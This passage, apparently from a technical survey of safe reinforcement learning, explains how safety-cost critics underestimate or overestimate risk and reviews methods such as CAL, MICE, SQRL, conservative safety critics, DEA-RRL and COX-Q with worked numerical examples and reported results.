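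For a cost critic, keeping the lower of two estimates is more dangerous than keeping the higher. In the ten-action example, if each action has two independent estimates and the algorithm keeps the lower, the lowest of the ten scores averages 6.3 instead of 6.9. If it keeps the higher, the average is 8.7, which is above the limit but still below the true cost of 10 because the policy picks the action with the lowest score.

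All ten actions are unsafe, and an action passes if its score is below 8. The table shows the results for each way of scoring the actions.

| Score for each action | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one action passes |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 6.9 | 82% |
| Lower of two estimates | 6.3 | 97% |
| Higher of two estimates | 8.7 | 23% |
| One estimate plus a margin of 4 | 10.9 | 1% |
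| One estimate plus a margin of 1 | 7.9 | 50% |

Keeping the lower of two value estimates can be cautious about cost if each estimate combines reward and cost, because the lower one then has less reward or more penalty. Markowitz and colleagues tested agents whose reward included a fixed penalty for each collision. In all their tasks with wheeled and point-shaped robots, TD3 and SAC underestimated the combined value, and they usually collected rewards well only when the penalty was close to zero. If a programmer splits the combined critic into separate reward and cost critics and keeps the lower estimate for both, the rule becomes dangerous because it favors low estimates of cost.

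### How a small error moves the penalty the wrong way

Underestimating cost distorts the updates to both the policy and the penalty weight λ. Reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly, but cost estimates also have to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit, because that determines whether λ increases or decreases.

Suppose the limit is 8, the policy's true cost is 9, and the estimate is 7. The algorithm should change the penalty weight λ in proportion to 9 − 8 = 1, which would raise it, but instead uses 7 − 8 = −1, which lowers it. The penalty keeps shrinking while the policy violates its limit. An error of 0.2 is enough to reverse the update if the true cost is 8.1 and the estimate is 7.9. Overestimating the cost is safer but wasteful. If the true cost is 7 and the estimate is 9, λ keeps rising, and the policy gives up reward to reduce a cost that is already within the limit.

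Even with a perfectly accurate critic, an algorithm can adjust λ wrongly if it averages the critic's estimates over the wrong states. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that the limit applies to the cost from the start of an episode, whereas earlier methods average the estimate over all states in the replay buffer. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 every 100 steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, its total cost without discounting is 10, but from a randomly chosen step only about 5 remains on average. With a limit of 8, the average over the buffer makes this robot look safe even though it exceeds the limit. The researchers instead store the first state of each episode in a separate buffer and use only those states to adjust λ.

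Markowitz and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, adjust λ using recently measured costs instead of the critic's estimates. In their constrained Safety Gym tests, their own algorithm reached the target cost. Constrained versions of SAC and TD3 also reached it but earned less reward. The target was fairly loose, at half the cost of an agent trained without regard to safety. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that every off-policy Lagrangian method will exceed its cost limit.

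Measured costs can correct λ, but they don't correct the critic that the policy learns from. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, while the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The learned cost model was trained without examples of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy takes the unsafe action, the measured cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises after every update. But the predicted penalty for the unsafe action is λ × 0, which remains zero however large λ becomes, so the policy keeps taking that action.

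### CAL

Wu and colleagues were the first to fully diagnose cost underestimation in off-policy safe learning. They studied SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and the penalty weight λ to SAC. They measured the current policy's true cost by averaging its discounted costs over 100 test episodes. On two tasks, the critic's estimates were far too low, and the policies often exceeded their cost limits.

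This comparison shows that the estimates are too low more clearly than it shows why. Old data in the replay buffer could also lower them, and the test does not separate that effect from the selection of low estimates. Wu and colleagues propose a method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), that does not need to separate the two because it adds a margin wherever the critics disagree.

CAL trains E cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. It then computes an *upper confidence bound* on the cost:

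Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation

The policy update and the λ update both use this bound instead of the ordinary estimate. But each critic's Bellman target uses only that critic's own estimate for the next state, so the margin the bound adds does not build up from step to step. CAL uses the lower of two critics' estimates for reward but not for cost. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, also aims to avoid underestimating cost, and does so by discarding the lowest part of the predicted cost distribution.

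Wu and colleagues used four cost critics for simulated walking and running robots and six for Safety Gym. They set k to 0.5 in every task but one, where it was 0.8. These margins are small, since k = 0.5 adds only 1 when the standard deviation is 2. Averaging the critics also gives some protection. If four critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 1, and the lowest of ten such means averages about 8.5 even before adding the margin. Averaging does not reduce errors that the critics share.

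The other half of CAL changes how strongly the policy responds to the limit. A margin alone makes the policy too cautious, and λ still adjusts slowly. CAL therefore replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max{0, λ + κ(Q_UCB − d)}

where Q_UCB is now the average bound over a batch of data, d is the limit and κ is a positive constant. This comes from a standard optimisation technique, the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Suppose λ is 1, κ is 10 and the limit is 8. If the bound rises to 8.5, the effective weight jumps to 6 at once. If it falls to 7.95, the weight drops to 0.5, and below 7.9 it is zero.

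Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough κ makes the policy and λ settle near a locally optimal solution. The policy then collects more data from the same region, the critics become more accurate there and agree more closely, and the margin shrinks. In their two example tasks, the disagreement fell towards zero during training and the bound approached the true cost. This process requires a steady supply of new data from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the critics might agree without becoming accurate. Wu and colleagues leave the fully offline case to future work.

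In one of these tasks, PointButton2, a robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles. Early in training, the margin was too small to raise the upper bound above the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs in the task, which makes them harder to learn. The disagreement-based margin was therefore least reliable when the robot most needed it, before the critics had seen many costly events.

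In tests in Safety Gym and on robots with speed limits, using six random seeds, CAL did better than three other off-policy methods when data were scarce. It also matched the reward and safety of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. The on-policy methods had 5 million samples each, and none of them met the safety limit in every task, although one earned more reward than CAL in several Safety Gym tasks.

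Setting k to 0, which removes one part of CAL, increased violations considerably, and in two button-pressing tasks the policy never settled within its limit. A larger k generally reduced the cost, but too large a value also reduced the reward. Setting κ to 0, which removes another part, made performance swing severely. The best κ ranged from 10 in most tasks to 1,000 for two of the robots, so someone applying CAL to a new machine would probably have to search for a suitable value.

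CAL also makes many more updates from each new piece of data than its competitors do, usually 20 per step. To check whether this gave it an unfair advantage, Wu and colleagues increased the number of updates for the other off-policy methods in two tasks. This improved their rewards but not their safety. The result fits the diagnosis, since repeated training on the same data gives the policy more opportunities to exploit an underestimated cost but does not correct the estimate.

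The test closest to offline learning was on a real advertising platform. The policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on its spending, and a missed target counted as a violation. Over four weeks the platform recorded 204.8 million bids, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week CAL brought in 226 units of payment, against 96 for the next best method, and its violation rate was 17.3%, against 19.5%. So the margin also helped with batches of old data, but violations were still common. Missed advertising targets are also much more common than serious accidents, so their cost is easier to learn.

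### MICE

A general margin raises the estimated cost wherever critics disagree, including in harmless places the robot has seldom visited. Gao and colleagues designed a method called Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) that instead raises the estimate near known dangers. They took the idea from flashbulb memory, the vivid recollection people often have of a frightening event.

MICE stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the ten most similar states in this memory and computes an extra cost, c_I, called the *intrinsic cost*:

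c_I = √(Σ K_i), where K_i = 0.001 / (l_i² + 0.001)

Here l_i is the distance to the i-th stored state, measured after a random projection has compressed both states to fewer dimensions. If all ten stored states coincide with the new one, c_I is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales these values and adds them to the cost critic's target:

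c + βc_I + γQ_c(s', a')

The factor β controls how much the memory counts. After each update, MICE compares the estimated cost with the discounted cost measured in recent episodes. It raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers β if it was too high. MICE also multiplies the result by γⁿ, where n is the number of updates so far. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500, so the extra cost eventually becomes negligible.

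Because the extra cost fades, Gao and colleagues can prove that the estimates converge to the true costs. The proof assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to each pair, so data would not be scarce. By the formula, the extra cost also fades on schedule whether or not the critic has become accurate, so the memory would do little to correct a network that still underestimates danger late in training.

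Gao and colleagues also bound the cost of the policy after each update. The bound is the limit d, minus the expected total of the added costs, plus a term that depends on how far the policy may change in one update. With the settings in their experiments, that term is about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost that taking one action from the new policy can cause in any state. If this change were 0.1, the term would be about 140, while the limit in the experiments was 25. The memory tightens the bound, but it is still too loose to certify that a particular robot is safe.

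Gao and colleagues added MICE to two existing on-policy algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds. In four navigation tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more. In four tasks with speed limits, it kept the cost below the limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and true cost also came close to zero.

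Gao and colleagues then compared MICE with the simpler remedy of using the higher of two cost critics' estimates. In two navigation tasks, this remedy reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the similarity of the two networks, whose errors tend to be correlated. This correlation probably contributes, but in the ten-action example, using the higher of two estimates still left a shortfall of 1.3 even when the errors were independent.

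A further experiment replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 15. All three lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, probably because adding the same amount everywhere doesn't help the policy learn which states to avoid. The benefit of MICE therefore seems to come from where it adds cost, not just from raising every estimate.

The same feature limits where MICE can be used. Its memory starts empty, so it gives no warning of a danger until the agent has encountered something similar. In the experiments the simulator reported every cost without error, whereas a real sensor may miss a near collision or report one that didn't happen. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, which would reduce the influence of a single bad reading. But the algorithm would have to estimate that future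 cost, and if the estimate were too low, a dangerous state might never be stored.

MICE also needs recent episodes from the current policy to fill the memory and adjust β. Li and colleagues think the idea could be adapted to off-policy learning. For self-driving cars, where collecting unsafe experience is too expensive, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from an existing dataset and reweighting its contents to suit the new policy. They did not test this, and it would work only if the dataset contained unsafe states similar to those the new policy might reach.

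## How off-policy training interacts with coverage

An agent that keeps acting adds new transitions to its replay buffer, so it can correct errors that a fixed dataset would leave in place. But most of the buffer comes from older versions of the policy. In a buffer of a million transitions, if the policy changed its behaviour 10,000 steps ago, only 1% of the transitions show the new behaviour, and a training batch of 256 contains two or three of them on average. If the new behaviour takes the agent close to hazards that earlier versions avoided, the critic has had the least training on the states the agent now visits.

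*MAD-TD* (2024) points out that even a buffer that covers both the old and the new policy well may still lack the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited. Suppose the old policy drove slowly through a narrow gap, and the new one drives fast along an open route. To update its values on the old policy's steps, the critic needs a value for driving fast through the gap. Neither policy ever did this, so the value is a guess, and bootstrapping carries it back to the starting point that both routes share.

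### When estimates diverge

Errors of this kind can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) studies when this happens. The "deadly triad", a name from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation means the same weights determine the values of many states, so an update for one state also changes the values of others.

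Their illustration, which goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997, has two states and a single weight w. The estimate is w for state s₁ and 2w for state s₂, which follows s₁. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. An update for s₁ changes w in proportion to

γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.98w, which pushes w further from zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so 50 updates turn a weight of 1 into about 107. Each update raises the value of s₁, but it raises the target by nearly twice as much. An agent learning from its own current behaviour would update s₂ several times for each update of s₁, and those updates would pull w back to zero. Off-policy data may contain too few transitions from s₂ to do this. If w starts at −1, it falls to about −107, so a cost critic's estimates could diverge towards large negative values.

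To find out how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate went beyond that. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. The share was 94% when the algorithm bootstrapped after every step, and 21% when it summed ten real rewards before bootstrapping. Estimates often passed a million and then came back below 100, and none became unbounded. Computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, called a *target network*, made soft divergence much rarer.

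Prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often, raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for a more stable variant. This is a problem for safety because designers would want to replay rare accidents more often. Some agents also played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. But designers could not use a cost critic with errors that large to check whether a policy met its cost limit.

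Later work has made divergence easier to prevent. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, and shows that it bounds the instability that off-policy data cause. In the paper's experiments, layer normalisation alone stabilised everything except Baird's counterexample, a small artificial problem from 1995, which also needed a penalty on large weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes DQN as inheriting the risk of divergence. Even a stable estimate can be wrong. If a critic settles at a cost of 3 for an action whose true cost is 30, it has not diverged, so a check for exploding values would not catch the error.

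### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found a failure that doesn't depend on divergence. They extended Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent experiment, in which two agents learned from the same data but only one chose the actions. They called the set-up *tandem* learning, after the bicycle whose riders travel the same route while only the front one steers. The set-up also resembles a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

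In the basic version, an active and a passive agent started with different random weights and trained on identical batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately across the 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. They tended to agree on the value of actions the active agent usually took, and agreed less on the value of other actions.

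Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether bootstrapping caused the problem by training the passive agent on targets computed from the active agent's values. The passive agent no longer overestimated values, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

In the *forked* version of the experiment, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the frozen original kept producing. Its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from its own initial policy. The same happened when the researchers dropped bootstrapping and trained the network to predict the total rewards that the original agent had received. The predictions were accurate for common actions and poor for rare ones. Overestimating a few rare actions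 is enough to ruin a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate.

The passive agent seems to fail because its data is missing actions. It did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game made little difference, presumably because it added no new actions to the data. A larger buffer mostly delayed the failure, and more training on the same data made it worse. When the passive agent also acted, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially if 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own behaviour, and disappeared at 50%.

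Some agents may not learn well when they generate only a small share of their training data. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) examined groups of agents that explore separately and pool their data. In one test, two agents trained on the same batches, and the one that had generated only a quarter of the data learned less effectively. The paper distinguishes coverage, which depends only on the data, from how off-policy the data are, which also depends on the policy being trained.

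Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless the network is strongly regularised. Later offline methods add such regularisation, so their successes don't refute the conjecture. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depends more on how an algorithm turns values into a policy, and on how well that policy generalises at test time, than on how well the algorithm learns the values. This fits the tandem results, in which small errors in the agent's actions led it into unfamiliar states. However, both papers measured reward rather than safety cost.

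### Accidents correct only one kind of error

The tandem results suggest that an agent needs to act on its estimates to correct them. When it estimates rewards, it tries the actions it has overestimated and finds that they are worse than expected, while random exploration corrects the ones it has underestimated. When it estimates safety costs, it tries actions that wrongly look safe, and the resulting accidents enter the buffer. But it avoids actions that wrongly look dangerous, so it collects no new data to correct those estimates.

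Suppose a filter blocks any action that has failed in more than 5% of its recorded uses, after a trial period of ten uses. An action with a true failure rate of 2% has an 18% chance of failing at least once in those ten uses, which puts its recorded rate at 10% or more, and the filter blocks it permanently. An action with a true failure rate of 20% has an 11% chance of no failures, in which case the filter allows it. The agent keeps using that action, and its first failure comes on average five uses later, usually raising its recorded rate above 5% so that the filter blocks it. Over a long training run, the remaining errors would mostly be overcautious ones.

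For severe harm, this form of correction is slow and requires the harm to occur. An action that causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses will on average be used 10,000 times before the buffer contains one example of the disaster. Most training batches will not include that example.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this loop. Gao and colleagues found persistent underestimation of cost in algorithms that continually collect new data, so new experience does not reliably remove the error. As the critic corrects one estimate, the policy can switch to another action whose estimated cost is too low. Excessive caution can also fade, because a network's estimate for an avoided action can change when it trains on similar ones, and random exploration will sometimes try the action anyway. A Lagrange multiplier makes costly actions less likely without ruling them out, so the loop should be strongest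 where a safety critic acts as a hard filter.

### SQRL

SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, trains a safety critic in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, and then uses it to filter actions while the agent learns a more dangerous task. The critic estimates the probability of failure under the filtered policy, which is the task policy with every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold removed.

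One method trains the task policy on the whole replay buffer but trains the safety critic on a smaller buffer of complete runs from the latest filtered policy. Old data would make the critic too pessimistic. Suppose a robot slows down near a pit, and then an early, almost random version of the policy drives it in. The critic's training objective takes the next action from the recorded data, so slowing down would look dangerous because of what the early policy did next. Sampling the next action from the current policy would avoid this, but the critic might then have to evaluate an action that the data don't contain. The small buffer avoids both problems but discards most of the recorded failures.

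During the first phase, SQRL looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. This gives the critic more data near the boundary between allowed and blocked actions, where an error is most likely to change a decision. The critic gets less data on safe actions whose estimated risk is far above the threshold, because the agent takes such an action only if every sampled action exceeds the threshold and this one has the lowest estimate.

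In the second phase, the published algorithm updates the policy but not the safety critic, so an accident won't correct any errors the critic makes about the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in this phase stays within the risk threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exactly right for every state and action it has experienced, and that the first phase covered everything the agent meets in the second. They state that their experiments do not rely on these assumptions, and list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as future work.

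SQRL still produced good results. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second then learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time. With the same algorithm but no safety critic, it fell about three times as often. In a third task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but performed the task better with the version that had no safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their filter as sometimes overly cautious in this task.

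### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately make the estimated probability of failure too high. They adapt CQL, an offline method that lowers the estimated rewards of poorly covered actions, and reverse its sign. Training minimises

α × (average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the current policy's actions) + ½ × (squared Bellman error)

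where Q_C is the estimated probability of failure and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first part pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy would take, and down for actions in the buffer.

With a separate table entry for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives an estimate that differs from its Bellman target by α(π/β − 1), where π is the probability of the action under the current policy and β is its share of the recorded actions in that state. Suppose braking makes up 90% of the recorded actions and accelerating 10%, while the current policy chooses each half the time. At α = 0.05, the penalty raises the estimate for accelerating by 0.2 and lowers the one for braking by about 0.02. The method is therefore cautious on average over the policy's actions, but it doesn't overestimate the risk of every action.

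This addresses the dangerous half of the loop but may worsen the other half. An action the policy has only recently begun to favour gets the largest increase, because the buffer has few examples of it. The filter may then block the action before the agent can collect more.

To choose an action, the agent samples up to 100 candidates and looks for one whose estimate is below

(1 − γ)(χ − measured failure rate of the previous policy)

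where χ is the allowed probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a measured rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the measured rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, and no action with a non-negative estimate can pass. The agent then takes the candidate with the lowest estimate, so it always acts, and the quality of its choice depends on how well the critic ranks dangerous actions.

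Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure, which holds with high probability after each update:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of an action. The final term has the same form as the one that loosened Gao and colleagues' bound for MICE, with δ as the limit on the policy change and ε_C as the largest expected change in risk from one new action. Even if ε_C were only 0.001, this term would be about 1.4 at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound would be useless unless Δ were large enough to offset this term. If the critic underestimates risk early in training, Δ is negative and the bound becomes even looser.

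The experiments are better evidence than the bound. In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of the other methods, one of which used an ensemble of safety critics, also got close to zero failures, but much later.

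Failures still occurred when the researchers set the allowed probability of failure to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training, and note that an agent that learns about danger only by failing must fail a few times. In this run, the failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Accidents supplied the data that the critic lacked, which is the first half of the loop.

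### Whose behaviour the estimate describes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner driver who runs off several narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and avoids them, and so never gains the experience that would change this opinion. The example is a criticism of Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a second policy, the *recovery policy*, takes over whenever a safety critic rates the task policy's action as too risky.

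In Recovery RL, the critic estimates what would happen if the task policy stayed in control. An untrained task policy crashes from almost anywhere, so almost every state looks unsafe. Zhang and colleagues' method, DEA-RRL, instead estimates what would happen if the recovery policy took over. A car 30 metres from a wall may be in danger with a learner at the wheel but safe with an instructor who can brake. Only states from which no policy could avoid the crash should count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues call these states *dead ends*, which are the same as the infeasible states of the feasibility approach.

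With exact estimates, DEA-RRL permits every action that Recovery RL permits, and usually more. The best recovery policy has the lowest possible risk in every state, so any action that is safe enough under the task policy is also safe enough under the recovery policy. This advantage may not hold with learned estimates, because a critic that underestimates risk could rate an action as safe when the recovery policy can't prevent the failure.

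Zhang and colleagues trained both filters on recorded data and attached each to the same task policy, which had learned without a safety limit. The table shows averages over 500 test episodes in Safety Gym, where any violation ended the episode.

| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Violations, Recovery RL | Violations, DEA-RRL | Steps overridden, Recovery RL | Steps overridden, DEA-RRL |
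|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 42% | 1% |
| DynamicEnv | 1.9 | 18.8 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 67% | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 11.6% | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| CarGoal1 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 61% | 33% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 0% | 0.2% | 99% | 78% |

Recovery RL overrode the policy far more often than DEA-RRL but was little or no safer in most tasks. The exception was DynamicEnv, where DEA-RRL had eight times as many violations as Recovery RL.

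The table shows that one filter was much too cautious, but not that its caution sustained itself, because both filters had learned from recorded data before the test. Recovery RL also intervened more often throughout online training, which is more consistent with self-sustaining caution. However, DEA-RRL doesn't repair this feedback loop. It freezes its safety critic and recovery policy when online training begins, so a safe action that the critic misjudged at the start stays blocked. Its advantage comes from a better initial estimate, which required two million recorded transitions (half of them from entirely random behaviour) that included a wide range of failures.

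### Caution where the critic is uncertain

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to conservative critics. If a critic raises its cost estimates nearly everywhere, the differences between the estimates for different actions shrink, and the policy gets little guidance about which actions are safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the extra caution on transitions that are both uncertain and costly. It measures uncertainty by how strongly a transition would change the critic's weights, takes a logarithm to reduce extreme values, and doubles the result if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

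This number then sets the strength of a CQL-style term for each transition. As printed, the term raises the estimated cost of the recorded action relative to randomly drawn ones, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues' penalty lowers the estimates for recorded actions. The printed formula alone would therefore not make an untried action look more dangerous.

After each update, the method also selects the most uncertain state-action pairs in the buffer and gives each a cost interpolated from nearby pairs with confident estimates. This smooths the critic's output in thinly covered areas without adding any information about them. If a narrow hazard lay between two well-known safe areas, interpolation would give it a low cost.

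Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true hazards in one navigation task. The mean squared error in the slope of the map was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for theirs. This supports the objection that indiscriminate caution distorts the signal the policy learns from. But the conservative critic came closest to the true contrast between safe and unsafe areas.

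The effect on safety was smaller. In that task, the average cost was 5.65 with the ordinary critic, 5.28 with the conservative one and 5.05 with the new one, against a limit of 5, and reward was highest with the new critic. In a harder button-pressing task with the same limit, the ordinary critic gave a cost of 4.04 and a reward of 2.5, while the new one gave a cost of 6.32 and a reward of 7.7. The new critic's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations in one task, but that is relative to an agent with no safety critic.

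### Keeping a record of old failures

A policy that succeeds in avoiding failures creates a different data problem, because it stops producing examples of them. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, warn that a critic may forget dangers as the share of safe transitions in its training buffer grows. They store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from both. If one in a thousand transitions in a mixed buffer is unsafe, a batch of 256 has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one unsafe transition, whereas drawing half the batch from a separate unsafe buffer would guarantee 128.

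Fixing the share of unsafe samples in each batch also distorts the classifier's risk estimates. In this example, a classifier trained on batches that are half unsafe would assign a risk of about 50% to a state whose true risk is one in a thousand. A designer can allow for this when setting the threshold, but shouldn't read the output as a probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues recommend against keeping old failures. An early policy may have fallen from a state that the current policy handles easily, but the old label would still mark that state as unsafe. Discarding old data avoids this error but risks forgetting real dangers. Ju and colleagues reduce the error from outdated labels by predicting only whether the robot will fall within a short period, which depends less on the policy's later actions. They also give less weight to failures further in the future.

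The short horizon allows each state to be labeled from what actually happened next, so the main part of training needs no bootstrapping and avoids the feedback between estimates and targets that drives the deadly triad. However, the critic does not account for anything beyond the horizon. On a simulated four-legged robot, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and its estimates became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

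The filter bases its safety estimate on the most pessimistic members of an ensemble, so it intervenes sooner when the members disagree. But the formula for the correction divides by a term that grows with disagreement, so the intervention is also weaker. The weaker correction lets the robot keep gathering data in unfamiliar states, where it also has the least protection.

After training on flat ground, the robot stayed upright more often than it did with two comparison methods when the researchers added uneven terrain, noisy actions and sudden pushes. The reported ablation varied the horizon length, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separate buffers.

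### COX-Q

Li and colleagues try to limit the cost an agent incurs while exploring. Off-policy agents often explore by shifting their usual action towards one that might earn a higher reward. Their method, COX-Q, takes the cost limit into account when choosing both the direction and the size of this shift.

When the estimated cost is within the limit, the *exploration direction* follows the most optimistic estimate of reward. When it is above the limit, COX-Q starts from the direction that improves reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts that direction if it would raise the cost or lower the reward. Suppose an action has two parts, speeding up and turning away from a hazard. Each unit of speeding up adds 3 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and each unit of turning away subtracts 1 from the cost. With λ = 1, the starting direction is 2 parts speeding up to 1 part turning away, which raises the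 cost by 2 − 1 = 1. The smallest change that prevents this increase gives 1.5 parts of each, so the reward still rises while the cost stays level.

The *step-length rule* then sets how far the agent moves. If the direction lowers the estimated cost, the agent takes the full step. If the direction raises it, the agent stops where the estimate reaches the limit, and if the estimate is already over the limit, the agent takes no step. With a limit of 10, an estimate of 8 and a rise of 4 per unit, the longest permitted step is 0.5. If the true cost were 12, the correct step would be zero, and a step of 0.5 would take the robot further over the limit. COX-Q also shortens the maximum step when the costs measured in recent experience exceed the limit.

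To counter underestimation, COX-Q learns the distribution of possible total costs. Each cost critic predicts *quantiles*, which are values that the total cost stays below with given probabilities. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all critics, discards the lowest few and averages the rest. Suppose two critics predict 0, 0, 0, 4, 20 and 0, 0, 2, 6, 30. The average of all ten is 6.2, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 7.75. But if the data contain no accidents and every quantile is zero, the average stays at zero however many COX-Q drops.

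On simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the limit, and its test costs soon fell almost to zero. Costs were rarer in the navigation tasks, where Li and colleagues turned off the truncation because it could hold back learning and instead used a cautious estimate from the upper part of the cost distribution. The critics still underestimated costs early in training, and the agent exceeded its limit both while collecting data and in tests. Later, the estimation error approached zero and costs fell below the limit. As in the first half of the loop, the violations came before the correction.

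Li and colleagues conclude that in tasks with rare costs, the main bottleneck is underestimation, not the exploration rule. Reward and cost pulled in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of the early steps, so adjusting the direction seldom mattered. They state that their theory assumes accurate value estimates, and that when the critics lack data, the cost of data collection "is not effectively controlled".

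The last test used a driving simulator with three scenarios involving other vehicles. The table adds up the results over all three, with 2,000 test runs each. An unsafe event in training is a collision or driving off the road. CPPOPID is an on-policy method, SACLag and CAL are off-policy Lagrangian methods, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting how unsafe its data collection is.

| Method | Collisions in 6,000 tests | Runs that timed out | Unsafe events in training |
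|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SACLag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions in tests, though CAL had fewer unsafe events in training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once in this experiment, so small differences may be due to chance. They also ran CAL with one update per step instead of its usual 20, to keep it from becoming too cautious when costs are rare.

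ORAC had more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q but was no safer in tests. Accidents may be necessary to correct a critic, but collecting more of them doesn't guarantee a better policy. All the methods remained far above the cost limit of 0.01. Each collision added 10 to the cost, so without discounting the limit allows one collision in 1,000 runs, and COX-Q had about 22 per 1,000. Li and colleagues had set the limit that low to keep the exploration rule active.

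Prioritised replay is one suggested way to improve the critic in tasks with rare costs. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that heavy prioritisation made value estimates less stable, which is a reason to test it carefully with the critic. Replaying accidents more often also helps only once the buffer contains one.

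## How much coverage a safety claim needs

Even a dataset without a single accident limits how common accidents can be. Suppose it contains 10,000 visits to some state, and no failure followed any of them. If each visit independently led to a failure with probability p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

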